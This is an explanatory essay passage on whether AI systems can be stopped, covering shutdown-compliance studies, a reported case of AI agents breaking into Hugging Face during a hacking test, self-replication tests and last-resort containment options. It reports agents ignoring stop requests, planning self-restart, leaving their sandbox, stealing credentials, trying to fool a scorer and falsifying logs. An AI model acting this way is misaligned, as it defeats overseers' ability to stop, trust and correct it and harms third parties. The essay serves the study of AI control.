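Unfinished work is a less convincing explanation for the results of an experiment that Fortune (2026) reported in April. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, to complete a simple task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to preserve the other model.

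Obeying would have finished the task, and the model taking the test was not the one facing shutdown. Omohundro's argument doesn't directly predict this either, unless the other model was somehow useful. Perhaps the models were reproducing a pattern from their training text, in which people protect their colleagues and machines in stories protect one another. That would make the behaviour less calculated, but the affected system would be no easier to switch off. The finding that all seven models did this doesn't show how often they did it.

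### Tests of newer models

The largest recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026), covers seven models, each from a different developer. It inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and recorded how each model responded. Two sets of recordings came from standard programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and a third, SWE-chat, came from developers' real conversations with a coding assistant. Each model was tested on 150 tasks, with six kinds of request placed at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

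An agent told to stop also has to decide whether the instruction is genuine. Attackers can hide false instructions in a file or web page that an agent reads, and an agent that obeyed them all would be easy to sabotage. The researchers therefore gave each request a digital signature and let the model ask for confirmation that the request came from the authorised operator.

With that check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the real conversations. The researchers also ran the two programming tests without giving the models a way to verify the request, and separately hid false stop requests in files and data on Terminal-Bench. The first three columns of figures below show how often each model failed to comply with a genuine request, and the last shows how often it obeyed a false one.

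| Model | Real conversations, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | False requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
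| Fable 5 | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that can't check whether a shutdown request is genuine may look obedient only because it stops for anybody. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually complied with genuine requests, but it also obeyed most of the false ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could check, it complied with every genuine request on Terminal-Bench. For Fable 5, the remedy seems to be an ordinary security measure, like the coded signal a range officer sends to a rocket.

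In the real conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the shutdown request and learned that it was genuine. Those failures made up a little under 1% of all the tests on these conversations. In about a fifth of all the failures on the real conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing the shutdown, so some failures may be clerical errors.

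The models often gave reasons related to the work, with some saying that the task came first or was nearly finished. When a budget warning told Kimi K3 to stop immediately, it took the warning as a reason to apply a fix quickly before the budget ran out. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, and the models gave none in about half of the SWE-bench failures. Still, these explanations fit the DeepMind team's view better than they fit a drive to survive.

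On SWE-bench, models also failed to stop more often when the request came later, with failures rising from 0.3% for the earliest requests to 1.2% for the latest, and from 1.6% to 6.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An operator may most want to interrupt an agent when it is about to complete something harmful, and on this test that is roughly when the models were least likely to stop. Terminal-Bench didn't show this pattern. Qwen failed most often there when the request came early, mainly because it treated the request as suspicious.

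The wording of the request also affected how often the models complied. On the real conversations, Qwen failed to comply with "Stop now, please" 18.2% of the time. Telling the models that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the fewest failures on all three sets.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average estimate was 0.79 for real conversations with a shutdown request added and 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use, so these judges could not tell the two apart. The programming tests scored 0.95 or more, so the models' low failure rates on them are less reassuring.

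These rates are far below Palisade's, but the experiments measured different things. Palisade gave models a chance to interfere with a shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues asked models to stop and recorded whether they did. In most failures on their programming tests, the model carried on with the task. Although Grok 4 often resisted in Palisade's tests and Grok 4.6 seldom failed in Biyani's, the difference doesn't prove that xAI fixed the problem.

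Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also pass all of these tests by persuading its operator never to send a shutdown request. The models were working towards goals given in their instructions, so a model that had picked up an unwanted goal in training might respond differently.

### A shutdown notice outside a test

*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (IT之家, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. An internal OpenAI model working as a researcher's assistant read in a company Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging its own restart, then dropped the idea.

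Instead it saved handover notes, told the researcher about the coming interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it updated its settings and moved itself to the new environment. IT之家 reports no interference with the shutdown itself, so this was not the kind of shutdown resistance Palisade's experiments describe.

Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not count the behaviour as misalignment, but he warned that a model that thinks about a shutdown and prepares for it could make other incidents more serious. The notes, the key and the new environment helped the researcher's assistant resume its work after an update, and they would be just as useful to an agent that its operators were trying to stop for good.

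## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They caused harm, unlike the OpenAI assistant that moved itself to a new environment. OpenAI had an off switch throughout, because it ran the test and could end it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, its staff looked into an alert about the agents and advised that stopping was unnecessary. OpenAI stopped the test on 19 and 20 July, after Hugging Face had already locked the agents out.

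### What the agents were set to do

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to find the limits of its models' abilities, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get.

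Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that no model had solved 198 of them, or 22%. A run ended when the agent submitted an answer or used up its budget, but not when the task was impossible. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved, an internal research prototype, to be highly persistent. Its agents rarely gave up, and instead looked for other ways to score. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198 unsolved tasks.

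OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, and reported a stranger motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

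They found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag and reject any they had not earned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer as one of their reasons.

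OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have submitted the flag it already had and received full marks, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, but the agents were working towards a score. Wiener's factory owner made the same kind of mistake when he asked for output although he wanted profit.

### How many agents took part

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them were communicating through a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Agents left their test environment and reached the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according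 to OpenAI's technical report. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, although many wrote that it was outside their task. A few refused. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

The transcripts behind these findings were so long that Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The researchers caught several errors and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

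### From the first warning to the last shutdown

The following sequence comes from OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI is the only source on its own response, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover that response.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
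| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the shared service offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC, and responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
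| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and blocks the test completely |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the prototype's model family has stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model running and shuts it down |

On 27 June, the responders correctly traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared service to communicate. They let the test continue, for reasons the report doesn't give. Perhaps the activity looked normal to them because hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability.

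On 5 July OpenAI switched off only the shared service. It treated the problem as a security fault, closed the hole the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. The leaders in charge did not know about the board or what it meant, although on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. Similarly, the Lion Air crew that survived the MCAS failure left the most useful facts out of the aircraft's log.

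The tests resumed with the same prototype and the same impossible tasks. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues could trace started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06, roughly three hours later.

Hugging Face noticed the attack without OpenAI's help. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had caused them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

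### Which part of the delay was longest

The answer depends on which problem OpenAI was supposed to notice. The first column below starts at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server. The second starts on 12 May, when an agent first left a message for other agents.

| Part of the stopping delay | From the break-in | From the first message |
|---|---|---|
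| Noticing | 8 days 7 hours | about 14 days |
| Deciding | 5 hours 34 minutes | about 54 days |
| Taking effect | at most 30 hours | at most 30 hours |

Noticing the break-in took about 85% or more of the time after it happened. When the time is counted from the first message instead, deciding to stop took nearly four-fifths of it, even though that period includes the two-day interruption in July. People at OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet against the rules, but did not treat this as a reason to stop.

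The second count is more useful for preventing a repeat, because the break-in grew out of behaviour that staff already knew about. It is also a little unfair to the staff, because the first message asked whether another agent had a missing file, and few people would have shut down a research programme over that.

Ending the test took about a day, but stopping the model took longer. Six days after staff reported that the whole model family was shut down, they found another version running. OpenAI had missed it even though it owned the computers and was looking for its own software.

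The break-in had already ended before the stop on 19 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably killed them, but don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's responders interrupted a later attack on OpenAI's own research systems, in which agents had gained full control of a group of computers.

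### Whether the agents resisted being stopped

OpenAI's technical report describes no attempt by the agents to prevent or delay the shutdown. This doesn't show that they would have accepted it, because the report mentions no warning to the agents and they may have had no chance to react. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the question. It was not one of the seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI, and the period they studied ended six days before responders began stopping the test.

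Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which counts against a general drive to stay on. A coordinator told one agent to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it went ahead. These agents often reasoned that they had already spoiled their own chance of a good score, so they had little to gain by continuing. This fits the view that current models keep running in order to finish a task.

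However, the agents' work could continue without them. The agent that started the main message board was running low on budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and more budget left. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Here, ending one agent's run did little to stop the process while its notes remained where the next agent could read them.

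Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with altered entries. All were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. OpenAI states in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately read. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. The difference matters because anyone who relies on a falsified record will take longer to notice a problem.

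### Thirty minutes to identify a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed what its staff do when they are unsure whether an alert is real. Automated monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to have staff notified within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

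A launch range has a similar rule for stopping when in doubt. Its officers end a flight if they have gone too long without good tracking data. OpenAI can tolerate more mistaken stops than a launch range can, because it can restart a test that it paused by mistake.

If the rule had applied on 19 July, responders would have had to pause the test by 12:33, about five hours before they began to stop it. In those five hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. They also solved one of their assigned tasks, three minutes before the responders acted.

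It is less clear whether the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The agents were doing what that alert indicated, so it was not a false alarm, and a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and staff who believe an activity is harmless may be tempted to call the alert a false alarm.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. With that much warning, a 30-minute decision would have been quick enough. The claim is plausible but flattering, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. It already had similar monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests.

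The company wants to depend less on staff responding to alerts. It is working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds, and on tools that can halt every run of a given kind across the company. Eventually, it wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. Automatic shutdown would remove most of the time spent deciding, but it cannot act on anything the monitors miss.

An automatic shutdown also has to be out of the agents' reach. The secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI's report does not describe the agents using them to silence it.

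### Poor containment or misaligned models

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that some experts suggested OpenAI had botched its test environment, and that a properly built one would have contained the agents. OpenAI's first statement also presented the episode mainly as a security incident in which safeguards had been reduced on purpose. There is good evidence for this reading, since OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls it uses in its public products can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

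Astral Codex Ten replies that this was a misaligned AI going rogue, and that anyone who plays it down as something else is missing the point. A misaligned model pursues something its developers do not want. OpenAI has moved towards this view. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, and later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

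Training had encouraged those strategies. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. According to OpenAI's technical report, this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the prototype. The agents also did not simply misunderstand their instructions. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face).

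Weak containment explains how the agents got out, and their training explains why they tried. But the evidence that their strategies were misaligned is stronger than the evidence that their goals were. Most of the agents were still trying to score well on the test they had been given, though some put the group's projects ahead of their own task. Nobody has shown that they had goals of their own that they would have pursued after the test.

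Both sides can cite the hundredfold reduction. As a crude estimate, it would have cut the 700 attackers to seven. Seven agents might never have found one another, and the attack depended heavily on cooperation. But a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in.

In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi calls the episode a "colossal failure of supervision" on top of the other two failures, because the agents ran for days without human monitoring. This criticism bears more directly on the off switch, since better containment and training would make a stop less necessary but would not help the people responsible recognise when they need one. After OpenAI's disclosure, other AI companies also reported worrying events, as ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes. The incident has also become an argument for emergency-stop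 laws, including a US bill whose draft is dated before Hugging Face's disclosure, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out.

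## Could an AI that had spread beyond its owner be stopped

OpenAI could end its agents' attacks in July 2026 by ending its test, because the models behind them ran on its own computers. An owner can't shut down copies running elsewhere this way. If a model's weights end up on other people's computers, those people can keep running it, and if the model broke into the computers, their owners may not know it is there. For a capable model this is still hypothetical, but researchers have begun to measure how close it is to happening.

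### What a spreading AI would need

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in 2025, divides an AI's spread into four parts: obtaining money or other resources, copying its weights out of its owner's system, getting them running on other computers, and staying there for a long time. The AI can stay only if nobody notices it or those who do cannot remove it.

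Copying the weights is a much bigger job than copying a worm. Slammer was a few hundred bytes long. A model with 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers) takes up about 4.5 gigabytes if each number needs half a byte, and a model with a trillion takes up about 500. Over a connection that sends 100 megabits a second:

9 billion parameters: 36,000 megabits ÷ 100 = 360 seconds, or 6 minutes

1 trillion parameters: 4,000,000 megabits ÷ 100 = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours

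A company's network staff might well notice 11 hours of heavy outgoing traffic. The larger model then needs several expensive data-centre processors at its destination, and their owner is probably using them for something else. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate at present because it needs too many resources. Small models can run on far more machines, but they are worse at everything else on the list.

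### How close current models are

In 2025, AISI tested five leading models on RepliBench. The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies use and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat.

Scores on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. It ran the tests in a sealed environment, using imitation payment companies and cloud providers where it could.

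RepliBench is also better at ruling replication out than at proving it possible. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to put them together. In a hypothetical eight-step replication, a model that completed each step 60% of the time would complete all eight only 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸).

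Retries greatly improve these odds. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a test worm whose full attack worked about 37% of the time. If attempts on different machines were independent, a worm with that success rate would take over at least one of ten similar machines about 99% of the time. But each failed attempt also gives somebody a chance to notice the worm.

Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiments on o3 and Grok 4, has since tested hacking and copying as a single task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) was the first study to do this with everything a working copy needs: the weights, the instructions and the supporting software. *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks* (Basckeira, 2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Claude Opus 4.6 had the 81% rate, while GPT-5.4 and a smaller Qwen model running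 on a single data-centre processor each scored 33%.

The conditions favored the agents. Live in the Future points out that every target had a processor able to run the model and ran a faulty web application that a competent administrator would have patched. The researchers had also told the agents to replicate, and nobody reviewed their commands.

In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of much smaller models on cheap household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. The openly published Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. KSL's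 *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that these tests left out some security steps.

Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. This projection is for a simplified test, and a real household network would be harder in some ways. But it may not be much harder, because off-brand television boxes are often badly secured and hardly anybody checks them.

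*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from the same month, is more sceptical and calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It counts one 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues, as weak evidence that models can replicate, and another, the RepliBench paper, as weak evidence that they can't. The review is right that neither study shows a model sustaining itself against realistic obstacles. The 2026 tests don't show that either, but they come closer because they test the whole sequence.

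### Whether a model would try

All these scores measure what models can do when asked to replicate. Transformer reports that AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Palisade's paper cites a 2024 finding that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developer would replace them. The two findings are compatible because the 2024 models were reacting to a situation researchers had set up.

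A model could also copy itself because copying is a good way to do its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep an AI service running under changing demand, and another in which an automatic process keeps shutting parts of the service down. Starting more copies is a natural response to either problem. The danger is that an agent will keep starting them after it reaches the limit its operators set.

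Even a model with no tendency to replicate could spread if a person instructed it to. A criminal might do this to create a worm that adapts to each machine.

### Weights that nobody can recall

One obstacle on AISI's list, getting the weights out, disappears if the developer has already published them. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, remove its safety controls and run it without a commercial provider, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains. If its developer, Z.ai, took down the original file, every downloaded copy would still work.

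An ordinary product recall depends on owners returning the product. Recalling an AI would depend on owners deleting a useful file, and the developer has no way to check whether they did. A software registry that withdraws an infected package can't check whether users deleted their copies either, but most victims want the malicious code gone.

Nobody can therefore withdraw the model that completed Anthropic's simplified replication test. Publishing the weights also helps defenders. Security firms found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, and defenders can run it even if they can't afford a commercial service or don't want to send their data to one. But unlike most decisions about software, publishing weights can't be undone, and the developer has to decide before anyone knows everything the model can do.

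### Agents that people build without an off switch

Some developers want an agent that even they can't stop or corrupt. An agent that manages other people's money, for instance, is easier to trust if its creator can't change its instructions and steal the funds.

A blockchain can hold the rules for the agent's money where no single operator can alter them. The AI model is far too large to run on a blockchain, so it runs on an ordinary server that somebody owns. However, some processors have a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. If the agent creates the password to its wallet inside that area, nobody else ever has it, so the developer can't take the money back.

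An agent that its owner can no longer switch off can still be stopped. Whoever owns the server it runs on can unplug that server. If the agent relies on a commercial AI model, the company that runs the model can cut off its access. The agent also has to keep paying for computing, so it stops if it runs out of money. These limits weaken if the agent earns an income and can move to another host when one refuses it.

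*Personality Self-Replicators* describes Moltbunker, a project that claims to let agents deploy and copy themselves across a network with no central gatekeeper. The author thinks Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam that will come to nothing, but that a working version could plausibly appear within about a year.

The same essay describes an easier way to spread. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, consists of a few small text files that hold its instructions and memory, and it sends its questions to a language model running elsewhere. It can reproduce by copying only those files, which is harder to spot than a model moving hundreds of gigabytes, but it still depends on the language model's supplier. According to the essay, such agents could do about as much harm as computer viruses and be about as hard to get rid of, but are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.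 The worry is that copies that happened to survive better would become more common.

### Working out who is attacking

Officials who suspected that an AI had spread would first have to establish that it was an AI acting by itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times to test this. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to advise the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

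The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. A government might threaten China with retaliation if it thought China was responsible, but it would need China's help to remove an AI from Chinese computers. Threatening China would also not deter an AI whose goal didn't depend on what happened to China.

Many participants in the exercise thought an effective response might be almost impossible if the attacker really was a rogue AI. Their pessimism was partly due to the scenario, in which the agents had already spread very widely. They might have been more hopeful if the scenario had begun a month earlier. Their priorities were faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand an attack, and a detailed plan made in advance.

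The Hugging Face break-in was a small version of the same problem. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it, and OpenAI took about a week after the break-in ended to connect the attack to its own agents. Both companies wanted to identify the source, and OpenAI had the agents' records on its own computers. A developer that feared a lawsuit, or a government that had built the agents as a weapon, might not share what it knew.

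### Containing an AI and eliminating it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment from neutralisation. Containment stops the AI from spreading or acting freely by taking away the computers, networks or power it depends on. Neutralisation removes it permanently. If people restore those resources before neutralising the AI, it can spread and act freely again.

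The paper also treats an AI that works against its operators differently from an accident, such as many automatic systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. An accident usually stops once somebody breaks the connection, so an automatic circuit breaker suits it well, like the rules that halt share trading in a crash. An adversarial AI may adapt to each measure, so people have to keep the measures in place until they have checked that the threat has gone. The response in each case grows with the severity of the incident:

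| Class | AI that works against people | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic stops, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Dividing or cutting networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns across a sector, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Class 0 is limited to one data centre, which is about the scale of what OpenAI did in July. Gruetzemacher expects a big jump in scale beyond that, because an AI that has spread past one data centre has probably spread to many.

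That makes it important to act early. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would become about seven in the 8 days and 7 hours that OpenAI took to notice the break-in. There would be 1,024 copies after 30 days and just over a million after 60 if nothing slowed them down. Defenders would have a few weeks to respond, whereas Slammer left them no useful time, but someone would have to be monitoring the television boxes the copies were running on.

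Dormant copies would make an AI that had spread hard to neutralise. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program running to monitor the news. When the program finds signs in the news that people are relaxing their precautions, it reassembles the model and restarts it. The AI would need stolen access to many devices and would run very slowly across them. But defenders who found no activity could not tell whether the AI was gone or only dormant.

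One sure remedy is to leave the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept this unless the damage was already close to existential. While the AI showed no activity, people would be very tempted to switch everything back on. A more practical step is to restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them.

Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to be fail-safe, so that a breaker disconnects the system if an AI tampers with it. This is sensible for a data centre but much less so for a power grid, because billions of people depend on electricity for food, water and medical care. He accepts that automatic breakers are generally a bad idea for power grids, yet he also suggests that a shutdown might have to go ahead by default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. Such a plan would share Perimeter's weakness,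 because an ordinary communications failure during a crisis could help trigger a destructive shutdown.

### A nuclear pulse in space

RAND has also examined what a government could do if the AI had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three last-resort measures that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. It assumes that the AI is an imminent threat to the government or to people in general, and excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer's pessimism about the three measures doesn't apply to an AI that is still in one building.

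The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates a sudden voltage in anything that conducts electricity. Near its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre:

1 cm of exposed metal: 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

This can destroy small electronic components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, which would cut the 500 volts to 50. Many large data centres may be well shielded. Nobody can determine the actual effect without setting off a weapon.

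The pulse is also weaker over most of its area than people imagine. Each explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take:

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

A bigger bomb doesn't help much, because the strength of the pulse levels off. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, since each one disturbs the upper atmosphere that the next one needs to produce its pulse.

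The pulse could also damage the electricity grid, telephones and computers that people would need to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded machines or stored back-ups, it might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers would see American missiles exploding above them and could easily conclude that a war had begun. Over Russia, a pulse might also cut leaders off from their forces, and loss of contact is one of the conditions for a launch order under Perimeter. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, and concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

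### Shutting down the internet

Turning off the internet would do less permanent damage. The aim would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and to keep its copies from working together. The internet has no master switch, so Vermeer looks at three places to interfere with it.

The largest network companies constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If they all withdrew these announcements, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. However, all or nearly all of them would have to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

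Shutting down the domain name system, which turns a website's name into a numerical address, looks easier but might not stop the AI. Twelve organisations run the system's 13 central servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because many other computers keep copies of the information. Even after that, the AI could use numerical addresses directly, since programs need the names far less than people do.

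Disconnecting the physical equipment is the most thorough approach but the least practical. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But satellites and private cables would still carry data, and disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites to cooperate.

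An internet shutdown would also interrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and much of industry. Vermeer judges that interfering with routes or names might be feasible, at least for a while, but that a complete physical shutdown isn't. None of these measures removes a copy that is already running. People would have to find those copies without the internet, much as administrators in 1988 had to fight the Morris worm after some had turned off their e-mail.

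### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release another program to fight the rogue AI, and he describes two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up processing time on useless calculations, leaving less for it. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Both versions could in principle reach any connected computer that the rogue AI could reach. The vermin would also slow down everyone else's programs, and removing them afterwards would pose the same problem as removing a worm. Their makers could build in a kill switch, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it. Vermeer treats the switch as optional for that reason, so the vermin might be released with no built-in way to stop them.

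The hunter must be capable enough to beat the rogue AI and yet stay under human control. The restrictions that keep it obedient may slow it down, and the rogue AI has no such restrictions. Vermeer isn't sure that the hunter can meet both requirements.

An experiment from Anthropic gives some reason for caution. Three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite a shared piece of software in a new programming language. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that agents with competing aims ended up using self-copying malicious programs against one another, though nobody had intended them to fight. Hunters from several countries, released in a hurry on the same computers, would have many more conflicting aims.

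Defenders have an important advantage in computing power, because the hunter can openly use whole data centres while the rogue AI has only the machines it can steal. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter. He judges AI tools more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but still highly speculative. He would use all three only in layers, with the pulse last. A hunter that travels over the internet would have to be released before the shutdown.

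He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing the spread matters most. If governments had agreed on plans beforehand, they could combine many local measures, which he expects to do less damage than a single global one.

### From a spreading AI to a global catastrophe

A program that people can't remove isn't necessarily a catastrophe. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted by Gruetzemacher, counts an AI as out of control when it operates outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". By that definition, a nuisance program on ten million television boxes might qualify. Anthropic recommends making devices harder to infect while preparing for a world in which self-copying programs "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in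 small devices* (2026). Anthropic evidently thinks people could live with some of these programs, as they have with old computer worms.

The argument for a global catastrophe needs more. Vermeer's description of an existential threat supplies several of the links:

1. A capable model gets loose, by its own actions or because somebody steals or releases it.
2. It finds enough computers and money to keep running and spreading.
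3. It pursues something that threatens people on a large scale.
4. It gains influence over important systems, including some that act in the physical world.
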